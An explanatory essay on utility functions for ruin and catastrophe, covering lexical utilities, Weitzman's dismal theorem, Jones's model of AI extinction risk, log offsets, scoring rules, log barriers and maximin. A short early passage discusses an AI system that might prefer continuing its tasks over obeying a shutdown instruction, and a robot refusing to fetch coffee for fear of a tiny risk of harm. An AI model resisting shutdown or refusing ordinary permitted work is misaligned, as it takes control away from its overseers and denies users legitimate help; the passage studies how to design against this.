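A designer can give avoiding ruin absolute priority without infinite numbers by using a lexical (or lexicographic) utility, which is a list of scores that the agent compares in order, using later scores only to break ties. The first score might be the probability of avoiding ruin, and the second might be the expected logarithm, with ruin counted as zero. An agent with this utility prefers a 1% chance of ruin to a 50% chance, and between two gambles with the same chance of ruin it prefers the one with the higher expected logarithm. Its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and violate only continuity.

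Such preferences are non-Archimedean. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any other number. Under a lexical utility, no improvement in the second score can make up for a loss in the first.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show why a designer might need a lexical utility. They want an AI system to obey an instruction to shut down even when it could achieve more by continuing to work. One method is to add a bonus for obeying. If the system's task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 11 is enough, but three such tasks need a bonus above 30. Because the number of tasks has no fixed limit, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus would be, but infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 8, so a system that obeys could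 no longer tell good work from bad. A lexical utility solves this problem by ranking outcomes by obedience first and by the tasks second.

The solution works well for shutdown because obedience has only two values, so many actions tie on it and the second score decides among them. The probability of ruin can take any value between 0 and 1, so two actions will rarely tie on it exactly. If an agent ranked this probability first, its second score would almost never matter. The agent would accept 0.01 instead of 100 to make a one-in-a-million chance of ruin very slightly smaller.

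Benavoli and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Driving has a small chance of killing someone, so a robot that gives absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They consider the shutdown instruction easier to handle because it is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as they do when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. For other kinds of disaster, a designer could create the necessary ties by treating all probabilities below some threshold as equal, but would then have to defend the threshold.

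### The pill experiment

Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, analyse an experiment in which subjects imagined being offered $220,000 to swallow one of a billion identical pills, one of them deadly. In 1998 about half refused. Some of them, and some subjects in a second experiment in 2009, said they would refuse however small the chance of picking the deadly pill.

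Expected utility theory can explain an ordinary refusal. A risk-neutral subject who refuses must value their life at more than $220 trillion, whereas the usual estimates that Blasco and Chichilnisky cite are between $1.7 million and $7 million. But a subject with a γ between about 6 and 11 could refuse while valuing their life within the usual range. The paper dismisses such functions because under one of them, with γ = 8, a coin toss between $100 and $200 is worth only $110.30. This comparison is misleading because it applies the function to the prize alone, whereas the pill calculation applies it to everything the subject has, including the value of their life. For someone with $2 million in total, the same function puts the toss's value less than a cent below its average of $150.

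Refusing at every probability is harder to explain. If death has a finite utility, then as the chance of death shrinks toward zero, the expected utility of taking the pill approaches that of being alive and $220,000 richer, which is higher than that of being alive without the money. The subject must therefore accept once the chance is small enough.

The logarithm can represent either kind of subject, depending on the dollar value assigned to death. Blasco and Chichilnisky assume that a subject who dies still has the reward, which puts death at $220,000. The table shows the largest risk of death that a logarithmic agent would accept for the reward under this and other assumptions, if its life and wealth are together worth $3 million.

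| Position of death | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| $220,000 | 2.6% |
| $1 | 0.47% |
| 1 cent | 0.36% |
| 0 | none |

Moving death from one dollar to one cent makes little difference, and moving it from one cent to zero rules out every risk.

The subjects who always refused probably do not have an infinite aversion to death. At a mortality rate of 1% a year, a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of dying about every three seconds. The earlier example of crossing a street to pick up $10 also suggests that people accept small risks for small rewards. These subjects may instead have distrusted the stated odds or disliked putting a price on their lives. The choice was also hypothetical, so they gave up nothing by refusing.

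Chanel and Chichilnisky (2013), in *Valuing life*, treat the refusals as genuine preferences and favour a criterion that combines expected utility with an extreme response to extreme events. In Blasco and Chichilnisky's version, the agent gives weight λ to the gamble's expected value and weight 1 − λ to the catastrophe whenever the catastrophe is possible. If a life is worth $3 million, a subject whose λ is below about 0.93 will refuse the pill however unlikely the catastrophe is.

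This criterion also violates continuity, because the agent's valuation jumps when the chance of death falls from tiny to zero. Unlike the logarithm, it gives finite scores and can rank a 1% chance of death above a 50% chance. But the penalty for a possible catastrophe is the same for every option that could lead to it, so if no option is completely safe, the penalty cancels out and the agent chooses by expected value alone.

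### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected utility can be minus infinity even when the probability of an outcome of exactly zero is zero. Suppose an outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, so it is almost surely positive. The logarithmic certainty equivalent is 36.8. At γ = 2, the average of 1/x is infinite, so expected utility is minus infinity and the certainty equivalent is 0.

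The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in the economics of climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much consumption a society should give up today to have one more sure unit in about two centuries. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, measured so that today's consumption is 1, and let Y = ln C. For a society with CRRA utility, the answer is

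E[M] = β · E[C^(−γ)] = β · E[e^(−γY)],

where β is the weight on the future and C^(−γ) is the marginal utility of future consumption.

If Y is normally distributed with known mean μ and standard deviation s, this equals β · exp(−γμ + ½γ²s²), which is finite. Economists use this formula widely, but nobody knows s, so Weitzman supposed that society has to infer it from n past observations and a prior belief that weights each value of s in proportion to s^(−k).

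Averaging the normal curves over the possible values of s produces a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but has fatter tails. As y becomes very negative, the density shrinks only as a power, |y|^(−(n+k)), while marginal utility grows exponentially, as e^(γ|y|). Their product therefore grows without bound, so E[M] is infinite.

For example, let n + k = 50 and γ = 2. Moving from y = −100 to y = −200 divides the density by about 10^15 but multiplies marginal utility by about 10^87. These outcomes are remote, since consumption at y = −100 is already about 4 · 10^(−44) of today's level. Marginal utility grows faster than the density shrinks only when consumption is below about 10^(−11) of today's level. With much weaker evidence, such as n + k = 10, that threshold rises to roughly 1% of today's level.

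Weitzman credited this example to John Geweke, whose *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) showed that expected utility under CRRA may cease to exist when the probability distributions or prior information change. Weitzman's own result, the dismal theorem, is more general. It does not require the original distribution to be normal, and it holds even if that distribution rules out unlimited catastrophes for each given value of s, because s itself has no known upper limit. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem.

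To state the theorem, Weitzman first made E[M] finite by setting a lowest possible level of consumption, D. He derived D from λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower probability of its own destruction. At γ = 2, D = 1/(1 + λ). Estimates of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest that λ is around 100, so D is about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman presumed that λ is much higher for a whole civilisation. At λ = 1,000, D is about 0.1%. The theorem is that E[M] grows without limit as λ does.

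The choice of λ can therefore dominate the result. If γ = 2 and the chance of falling to the floor is one in 10,000, that chance alone adds about β to E[M] when λ is 100, and about 100β when λ is 1,000. For comparison, E[M] is β if consumption is certain to stay at today's level.

Weitzman argued that climate change was a plausible case of this kind. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5% and above 20°C at about 1%, based on 22 studies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had cited in 2007 and an allowance for further releases of greenhouse gases. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", but he considered the uncertainty itself a reason for concern.

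The theorem covers every γ above zero, including the logarithm at γ = 1, because it concerns marginal utility. Weitzman expected other measures, such as the certainty equivalent, to give similar results. They do for γ above 1, but not for the logarithm. The expected value of ln C is μ, so the logarithmic certainty equivalent is e^μ no matter how uncertain s is. A society with logarithmic utility would pay an infinite price per unit for the first infinitesimal amount of guaranteed consumption, but only a finite sum for any definite amount. At γ = 2, expected utility is minus infinity, and society would give up nearly everything it has today to guarantee its descendants a cent.

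### Objections to the theorem

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objected first to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. Suppose that society could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If γ is above 1 and an impact would reduce consumption to zero, society should pay even if the probability of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies tolerate such small risks when preventing them is prohibitively expensive, so Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. Logarithmic utility has the same defect when consumption can be exactly zero.

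He also showed that a fat tail is not enough by itself. Suppose the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k. Expected utility is then finite if γ < k + 2, and expected marginal utility is finite if γ < k + 1. The uniform distribution above has k = 0, so expected utility becomes infinite at γ = 2. With logarithmic utility, expected utility is finite for every density of this form.

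To estimate the tail, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than 50% occurred in 1.1% of country-years. He concluded that, with a tail parameter of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if risk aversion, γ, were at least 4, which he thought higher than people's usual level.

This threshold seems to be too high by 1. His estimates describe the probability of falling below c, which shrinks as c³ when the parameter is 3. The density then shrinks as c², so k is 2 and the threshold is 3. For the most extreme declines, he estimated parameters of about 2.3 to 2.4, which would put the threshold inside Toda's range of 2 to 5 for most people's γ. The historical record is therefore less reassuring than Nordhaus thought. It is also weak evidence about near-zero consumption, because even the worst declines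 left people with some income and the pattern may not continue below the levels in the data.

Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to put an upper bound on the uncertain parameter. From 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, Nordhaus derived a bound of about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. He cited a proof by Costello and colleagues that such a bound removes the infinity. Weitzman had already answered that damage at very high temperatures would remain almost unbounded in practice. He added that replacing infinity with a large number helps little if the number depends on an arbitrary cutoff.

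Nordhaus's point about policy is harder to answer. The theorem concerns the value of an extra unit of consumption and does not include policy. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, their probability should not affect what society does about asteroids, even if they make expected utility infinitely low. The value of a climate policy likewise depends only on the outcomes it changes.

The two economists disagreed less about the practical lesson. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but argued that the theorem held only under limited conditions. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities. His claim that the answer can depend on a poorly known floor still holds when the infinity is removed, but it supports studying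 the floor carefully more than it supports unlimited spending.

### Extinction with a finite utility

Weitzman's model represents a catastrophe as a collapse in consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* calls this approach standard but points out that catastrophes such as pandemics do most of their damage by killing people. A model can instead give death its own utility, separate from the utility of any level of consumption.

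Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, does this for a society deciding how long to use an AI technology that speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. He gives death a utility of 0 and adds a constant ū to the utility of consumption, so that being alive is worth something. With log utility, u(c) = ū + ln c. Using the AI for T years raises consumption to c = c₀ · e^(gT), but humanity survives with a probability of only e^(−δT). Expected utility is therefore proportional to

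e^(−δT) · u(c₀ · e^(gT)).

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives u(c)/(c · u'(c)) = g/δ. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should continue until this value rises to g/δ, the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction.

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so Jones starts the value of life at 6 and chooses ū to match. He assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% annual risk of extinction, so the ratio of growth to risk is 10. Under the logarithm, the value of life reaches 10 only when ln c has risen by 4, so consumption must grow 55-fold. This takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. At γ = 2 the value of life rises much faster with consumption, so society stops after 4.5 years, with consumption 57% higher and a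 total risk of 4%. At γ = 3 it accepts a total risk of 2%.

These results depend heavily on the assumed danger, and Jones describes his two values for it as completely made up. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio falls to 5, below the current value of life, so society should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

His richer model replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and mortality may fall by half. The table gives the largest risk of extinction at which adopting the AI is still worthwhile.

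| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With exactly logarithmic utility, society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, because ln c has no upper limit. Jones finds this unappealing. At γ = 2, current consumption gives a utility of 6 and utility cannot exceed 7, so infinite consumption would raise it by only one-sixth. Lower mortality raises the acceptable risk because longer lives add years of utility, and the ceiling on utility in each year does not limit the number of years.

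The model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would justify lower cutoffs. The model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer.

The logarithmic society accepts so much risk partly because of the consumption level that the model treats as equivalent to death. With ū = 6, that level is e^(−6), or about 0.25%, of current consumption, which is $99 a year. The same calculation gives about $5,700 a year for γ = 2 and $11,100 for γ = 3. Many people in poor countries live on less than $5,700, so for these values of γ the model implies that their lives are worse than death. This is a good reason not to apply Jones's value of ū to the whole world, even for a designer who agrees with the low cutoffs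 at γ = 2.

A designer can keep ln c as the curve for the living and still get a very different decision by changing only how bad death is compared with living. Treating death as equivalent to living on $1.82 a year, rather than $99, raises ū from 6 to 10 and makes a year of life worth $400,000. In the simple model with a 1% annual risk, the accepted risk of extinction then falls from 33% to zero.

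## Finite versions of the logarithm, and logarithms in loss functions

A designer who wants the logarithm's shape, but not its value of minus infinity at zero, can alter it in several ways. Each implies a different attitude to ruin. We can compare these attitudes using a choice between 1 for sure and a gamble that pays 0 with probability p and 100 otherwise. A risk-neutral agent takes the gamble if p is below 99%. An agent with plain logarithmic utility takes it only if p is zero.

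### Adding an offset

The simplest repair is to add a small constant ε inside the logarithm, so that u(x) = ln(x + ε) and ruin has the finite utility ln ε. The agent is indifferent between the two options when

ln(1 + ε) = p · ln ε + (1 − p) · ln(100 + ε).

Solving for p gives the largest chance of ruin that the agent will accept.

| Offset ε | Largest acceptable chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
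| 0.01 | 50% |
| 10^(−6) | 25% |
| 10^(−12) | 14% |
| 10^(−198) | 1% |

The offset thus determines the utility of ruin, but each tenfold cut in ε lowers that utility by only 2.3. A designer might add 10^(−12) to prevent an error at zero, and get an agent that accepts a one-in-seven chance of ruin for a hundredfold gain. To bring the acceptable chance down to one in a million, ε would have to be about 10^(−2,000,000). The smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is about 5 · 10^(−324), and with that offset the agent still accepts a 0.6% chance.

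An offset also makes the agent less cautious as it approaches ruin. Its relative risk aversion is x/(x + ε), which is close to 1 when x is far above ε, but falls to ½ at x = ε and to 0 at x = 0. If ε = 1, an agent with 0.1 left would stake all of it on a coin toss that pays more than 0.21 for a win, barely above the fair prize of 0.20. If ε = 0.01, the prize would have to be above 1.20.

### Why the offset depends on units

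An offset is an amount of whatever x measures, so it has units. Suppose the amounts above are in dollars and the designer uses ln(x + 1), a form that also appears in some reward functions in machine learning. The agent accepts an 85% chance of ruin. If the designer then switches to cents but keeps the same formula, the offset shrinks from a dollar to a cent, and the agent accepts only 50%. The reason is that

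ln(100x + 1) = ln 100 + ln(x + 0.01),

and the constant ln 100 doesn't affect any choice.

Chen and Roth (2024), in *Logs with Zeros?*, show that this causes serious problems in statistics. Economists often want to know the average percentage effect of a policy on something that can be zero, such as hours worked. Many use ln(1 + Y) or a similar function and read the result as a percentage. But a change from 0 to 10 hours can't be expressed as a percentage, and the value the function gives it depends on the units. If the policy changes the share of people at zero, a researcher can get an estimated effect of any size by choosing the right units.

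Multiplying Y by a large number a changes the estimate by roughly ln a times the change in the share of people above zero. Chen and Roth checked this on published papers. In one South African trial, participants who received certified test results were 5.5 percentage points more likely to have an outcome above zero. Multiplying the outcome by 100 should add about 0.055 · ln 100 = 0.253 to the estimated effect, and it raised the estimate from 0.201 to 0.453. Multiplying by 100 changed the estimate by more than 100% in five of the ten papers they re-ran. Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications*, reanalysed 46 papers and found that 14% to 37% of the main estimates gained or lost statistical significance after modest changes to the method.

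This criticism applies only partly to objectives. A percentage should not depend on units, so an estimate that does is not a percentage. A utility function, however, can legitimately contain a fixed sum such as one dollar, and Chen and Roth accept ln(1 + Y) for someone whose utility has that form in a particular unit. A change of units matters for an agent's choices only if it reverses the ranking of two options.

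It will rarely do so if both options have the same chance of ruin and otherwise pay much more than ε, but it easily can if their chances of ruin differ. For example, dividing ε by 100 lowers the utility of ruin by 4.6 and leaves the utility of large outcomes almost unchanged. The agent would then give up about 4.5% more of its wealth than before to remove a 1% chance of ruin.

The agent becomes risk-neutral as ε grows, while shrinking ε toward zero brings its choices closer to those of the lexical utility that puts avoiding ruin first. Mullahy and Norton (2024), in *Why Transform Y?*, find a similar range in regressions, where the estimated effects lie between those for the untransformed outcome and those from a model of whether the outcome is zero. Since no value of ε is a neutral default, it is sensible to decide how much risk of ruin is acceptable in a typical choice, solve for ε, and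 report it with its units.

### Clipping and subsistence floors

Clipping replaces ln x with ln(max(x, ε)), so every outcome below ε counts as ε. In the choice between a sure 1 and the gamble, clipping at 0.01 gives the same 50% limit as an offset of 0.01. Near ruin, however, clipping makes the agent reckless, because the clipped curve bends upward at ε and so is not concave. An agent with 0.01 loses no utility by falling to 0, so it would trade all it has for a one-in-a-million chance of 1. An agent with 0.015 would stake everything on a coin toss that pays 0.023 or nothing, although the average payoff is below 0.012.

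Clipping therefore makes sense only if outcomes below ε are as bad as ruin, as they may be for a firm that cannot pay its debts. It also makes the slope of the objective zero below ε, so an optimiser that follows the slope gets no information there about how to recover.

With a subsistence floor, the utility is ln(x − c), where c is the amount the agent needs to survive. The floor moves the point where utility falls to minus infinity up from 0 to c, whereas an offset moves it down to −ε, which no outcome can reach. Relative risk aversion is x/(x − c). With c = 2, it is 2 at x = 4 but only 1.02 at x = 100, so the agent is most cautious when it has little to spare.

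In Kelly's game with a 60% chance of winning, this agent would set c aside and stake 20% of the rest. If it had 100 and c were 80, it would stake 4. This policy is reasonable for anyone who can keep the subsistence amount safe. If every option carries some risk of falling to c, the function cannot rank them. Below c the function is undefined, so it cannot guide an agent that already has less than it needs.

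### Assigning a value to ruin

A more direct repair keeps ln x for positive amounts and sets u(0) = −K. Chen and Roth suggest this to researchers who want their estimates to reflect diminishing returns, because it makes the value of escaping from zero explicit. In the choice between a sure 1 and the gamble, the largest acceptable chance of ruin is

p = ln 100 / (ln 100 + K).

With K = 456, the agent accepts 1%, and with K at about 4.6 million, it accepts one in a million. Both values of K are ordinary numbers that a designer can write down, unlike the offsets that would have the same effect.

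If u(0) = −K, positive outcomes below e^(−K) are worse than ruin, so K must be large enough that e^(−K) is no larger than the smallest positive amount that can occur. If K = 4.6, for example, ending with 0.005 is worse than ending with nothing. K also depends on units. Switching from dollars to cents adds 4.6 to the utility of every positive amount, so the designer must also add 4.6 to u(0) to keep the same preferences.

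Fitzgerald and colleagues count this kind of calibration among the proposals that fail to solve the problem in statistics. A researcher who wants to measure an effect has no good reason to prefer one K to another. The objection has less force against a designer, because a designer's K is supposed to be a value judgement.

With any finite K, a large enough prize can outweigh ruin. At K = 4.6, raising the prize from 100 to 10,000 raises the acceptable chance of ruin from 50% to 67%. But at K = 456, the prize would have to reach 10^198 to justify a 50% chance of ruin, so the problem disappears for most quantities that have a realistic maximum.

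### Limiting the probability of ruin

A designer who wants no prize to outweigh ruin can set a separate limit on the probability of ruin and let the agent choose among the options within the limit. Under a limit of 1%, the agent rejects a 1.1% chance of ruin whatever the reward. Unless the utility function also penalizes ruin, the agent has no reason to prefer a 0.1% chance to a 0.9% chance. If every option exceeds the limit, the rule does not determine a choice. The designer must also specify what period the limit covers, because an agent that takes a 1% risk in each of 100 independent decisions has a 63% chance of ruin.

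Bayraktar and Young (2012), in *Maximizing Utility of Consumption Subject to a Constraint*, study an investor who decides how much to spend and how much to put into a risky asset, and who must keep the probability of going bankrupt before death below a given level. They show that the best plan is the same as for an investor who has no such limit but receives a fixed, finite utility P at bankruptcy. A lower P gives a lower probability of bankruptcy.

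However, the match holds only for a particular starting wealth and market. If better investments become available, an investor with a fixed P might accept more risk of ruin, while an investor with a fixed limit on that risk cannot exceed it.

P is also easy to set badly in their model when utility is logarithmic. Because ln 1 = 0, the seemingly neutral choice of P = 0 makes bankruptcy as good as spending one unit a year until death. How good that is depends heavily on whether the unit is a dollar or a thousand dollars. The probability of ruin falls to zero only when P is as bad as spending nothing until death. Under the logarithm that is minus infinity, so every finite P leaves some risk of ruin.

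Limits can also cover large losses short of ruin, which a logarithmic agent is willing to risk. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) considers a bet that gains 15% of the stake with 95% probability and otherwise loses 95% of it. A logarithmic agent stakes two-thirds of its wealth, and its expected largest percentage fall from a previous peak is about 90%. Limiting that expected fall to 20% reduces the stake to about a tenth of wealth.

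Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, instead limit the probability that wealth ever drops below a share α of its starting level to at most β. This limit is hard to impose directly, so they prove that a simpler condition guarantees it. If R is the factor by which wealth changes in one round, the condition is

E[R^(−λ)] ≤ 1, where λ = ln β / ln α.

An agent with CRRA utility and γ = 1 + λ finds a bet at least as good as not betting exactly when the bet meets this condition. The logarithmic agent therefore chooses its stake from among the bets that this more risk-averse agent would accept.

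If the designer allows at most a 10% chance of ever losing more than 30%, λ is about 6.5 and the agent with the veto has a γ of about 7.5. In the 60% game, the stake falls from 20% to 5.4%, and long-run growth falls from 2.0% to 0.9% a round. The unrestricted Kelly stake meets the condition for λ no higher than 1, which guarantees only that the chance of ever losing more than half is below 50%.

### The logarithmic scoring rule

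The infinite penalty at zero is useful for some purposes. A scoring rule rates a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The logarithmic rule, which *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) traces to a 1952 paper by Good, scores a forecast as ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. In machine learning, the average of −ln q is the cross-entropy loss, and developers train language models to minimise it when predicting the next piece of text.

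The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but reports q, the expected score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Its derivative, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, so the forecaster does best by reporting p. Rules with this property are called strictly proper. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the logarithm is essentially the only such rule based just on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

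Other strictly proper rules penalize false certainty much less. Suppose an event occurs after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it one in a million. Their Brier scores, which are squared errors, are 0.98 and 1.00, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −13.8. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the logarithmic rule makes sense for someone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. Insurers are one example. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that a probability of zero would suggest free insurance.

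The infinity does less harm here than in a utility function for wealth because forecasters can avoid it with little loss of score. Someone who is sure that it will not rain can report a 0.1% chance instead of zero. This lowers the score by 0.001 if it stays dry, and if it rains the score is −6.9 instead of minus infinity. With wealth, an agent cannot avoid the infinity if every option carries some risk of ruin. Language models avoid it automatically because their probabilities usually come from the softmax function, which never gives exactly zero, apart from rounding.

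*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) links the logarithmic scoring rule to a bettor with logarithmic utility who divides all his money among the horses in a race in proportion to his forecasts. If he gave the winner a probability of q and it pays odds of k, his wealth is multiplied by kq, and its logarithm changes by ln q + ln k. He therefore loses all his money if he gave the winner a probability of zero.

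*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) reports Reinhard Selten's 1998 objection that the logarithmic rule is unbounded and too sensitive to small changes in a forecast. For example, a forecaster who gives the actual outcome a probability of 99% on 999 occasions and 10^(−100) on one has an average score of −0.240. A forecaster who gives it 80% every time scores −0.223 and ranks higher. This ranking is good if one confident error could be a disaster, but strange if all 1,000 forecasts matter equally.

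Clipping the score limits the penalty for a single error, but it also rewards dishonesty. If every probability below 0.1% counts as 0.1%, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.2% chance gets a better expected score by reporting 0%.

### Log barriers

A log barrier uses the same infinity to keep an optimiser inside a permitted region. If d is the distance to a limit, the designer adds the term −μ ln d, which rises without bound as d approaches zero, to the objective being minimised. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) contrasts this with exterior penalties, which apply only after the system has crossed the limit and so do not guarantee that the system stays inside.

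The parameter μ determines how far from the limit the optimiser stops. Suppose a machine earns one unit of reward for each unit of speed x and must stay below a speed of 10. It maximises

x + μ ln(10 − x).

The slope is 1 − μ/(10 − x), which is zero at x = 10 − μ. With μ = 1 the machine settles at 9, and with μ = 0.01 at 9.99. A smaller μ therefore gives up less reward but leaves a smaller margin for error. If each unit of speed earns r instead of 1, the margin is μ/r, so with μ = 1 and r = 1,000 it is only 0.001. A speedometer error of 0.01 could then take the machine over the limit.

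Small values of μ also make the objective hard to optimise. With μ = 0.01, the slope is 0.9 at a speed of 9.9 but −9 at 9.999. An optimiser that moves by 0.2 times the slope would jump from 9.9 to 10.08, where the logarithm is undefined. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore chooses the size of each step to avoid such jumps.

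Measurement errors make the problem worse because the barrier's slope has the distance d in its denominator. If the true distance is 0.01 and the estimate is off by up to 0.005, the estimated slope may be anywhere from two-thirds of its true value to twice that value.

The optimiser must also start inside the permitted region, since the barrier is undefined outside it. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) first searches for a permitted starting point, and counts it as an advantage that existing methods can do this. But if the system learns by acting in the real world, the search may itself break the limit. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) aims to keep a learning system safe by approaching the best solution from inside the permitted region, but this works only if the designer already has a safe policy.

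A barrier's effect depends on which quantity it limits. *IPO* (2019), a method for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), puts the barrier on a policy's expected cost. The penalty is infinite when the average cost reaches the limit, but not when the cost of a single run does. If the limit is an average cost of 25, the barrier permits a policy that has zero cost in 99% of runs and a cost of 2,000 in the rest, because its average cost is 20.

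*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) criticises limits on expected cost for this reason. In a simulated driving task, the paper compares such a limit with one that counts only the cost above the budget in each run. With the limit on expected cost, the system's average cost stayed just below the budget, but individual runs often exceeded it, and some had more than twice the permitted cost. Counting only the excess almost eliminated overruns and reduced the reward relatively little. The method does not use a log barrier, but a designer could put one on the expected excess instead of the average cost.

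## Minimum-based utilities and the worst case

A designer who cares mainly about the worst case can use the minimum instead of the logarithm. The minimum may be over the outcomes an option could produce, over the probability models that could be true, or over an amount and a fixed cap, and each choice expresses a different attitude to harm. For an even chance of 4 or 100, the minimum over outcomes is 4. If the chance of 4 could be anything from 30% to 70%, the worst case is 70%, which gives an expected amount of 32.8. With even chances and a cap of 50, the expected value of min(x, 50) is 27.

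### The worst outcome

Maximin scores each option by its worst possible outcome, so no gain elsewhere makes up for even a slightly lower worst case. For example, a maximin agent prefers a sure payoff of 4.01 to a gamble with equal chances of paying 4 or 1,000,000.

The agent also ignores everything above the worst case. It is indifferent between a sure 4 and an even chance of 4 or 100, although the gamble cannot turn out worse. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, notes that maximin therefore violates strong dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer an option that is better in some state of the world and worse in none. Leximin avoids this by comparing the second-worst cases when the worst cases tie, so it picks the gamble.

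### The worst probability model

The rule that the statistician Abraham Wald studied takes the worst case over probability distributions, though philosophers and economists often attribute maximin to him. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered an experimenter who does not know which distribution F generates the data. The risk of a procedure under F is the expected loss from the final decision plus the expected cost of the observations. A minimax procedure has the lowest maximum risk over all the distributions F might be.

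Wald's rule takes expectations before looking for the worst case, which makes a large difference. Suppose a factory tests nine items before deciding whether to ship a batch. An unlucky sample can lead any sensible procedure to ship a bad batch, so the worst single outcome is the same for all of them. But their worst expected losses differ, so Wald's rule can choose among the procedures. The rule becomes maximin over outcomes only if each distribution makes one outcome certain. Wald thought minimax seemed reasonable when prior probabilities for the distributions do not exist or the experimenter does not know them.

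Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived a similar rule from conditions on preferences. They start from Daniel Ellsberg's example of two urns, each containing 100 balls. Urn A has 50 red and 50 black balls, while urn B has an unknown mix. Within each urn, many people are indifferent between betting $100 on red and betting it on black, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability for red in urn B explains this, because if red has less than a 50% chance, black must have more.

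A set of probabilities explains the preference for urn A. If the agent thinks urn B could contain from 30 to 70 red balls and scores each bet by its lowest expected payoff, both bets on urn B are worth $30 and both bets on urn A are worth $50.

The agent can also hedge by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. This gives it a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix of colours, so the hedge is worth $50. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition rules out preferring the hedge to two equally good bets, because it requires a mixture of equally good options to be exactly as good as each of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore weaken independence so that it applies only when the agent mixes both options with something whose value does not depend on the unknown state. They add uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as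 good as either. They keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, and require that an option with results at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.

They prove that preferences meet these conditions exactly when the agent scores each option f by

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where u is a utility function and C is a closed, convex set of probability models. If C contains one model, this is ordinary expected utility. If C contains every possible model, it is maximin over outcomes.

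The set C expresses caution about unknown probabilities, while the curve u expresses caution about harm with known probabilities. With logarithmic utility, for example, a known even chance of 4 or 100 is worth 20 to the agent, but only 10.5 if the chance of 4 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A designer who wants both kinds of caution has to choose u and C. The theorem shows how to infer C from an agent's preferences, but not how wide a designer should make it.

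### A cap on the amount

The function u(x) = min(x, c) is an ordinary utility function, so an agent that maximises its expected value meets all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The function's slope is 1 below the cap c and 0 above it. With c = 50, the agent values an even chance of 10 or 40 at 25, the average, so it is risk-neutral below the cap. It is indifferent between a sure 60 and an even chance of 50 or 1 million, because all these amounts count as 50. The agent is risk-averse only when a gamble has outcomes on both sides of the cap.

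Since min(x, c) = c − max(c − x, 0), an agent that maximises the expected value of min(x, c) is minimising its expected shortfall below c. Like the loss-averse agent with a kinked utility function, it is averse to harm but not especially to ruin. If c = 50 and the agent has 10, it would accept a gamble that either ruins it or brings it to 50, as long as the chance of ruin is at most 80%. Once it has 50, it would refuse any gamble that could leave it with less, however large the prize.

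A cap thus makes an agent very cautious once it has enough. When it has too little and the prizes stay below the cap, it acts like a risk-neutral agent. The cap also stops huge prizes from dominating a decision, as Cramer's cap did in the St Petersburg game.

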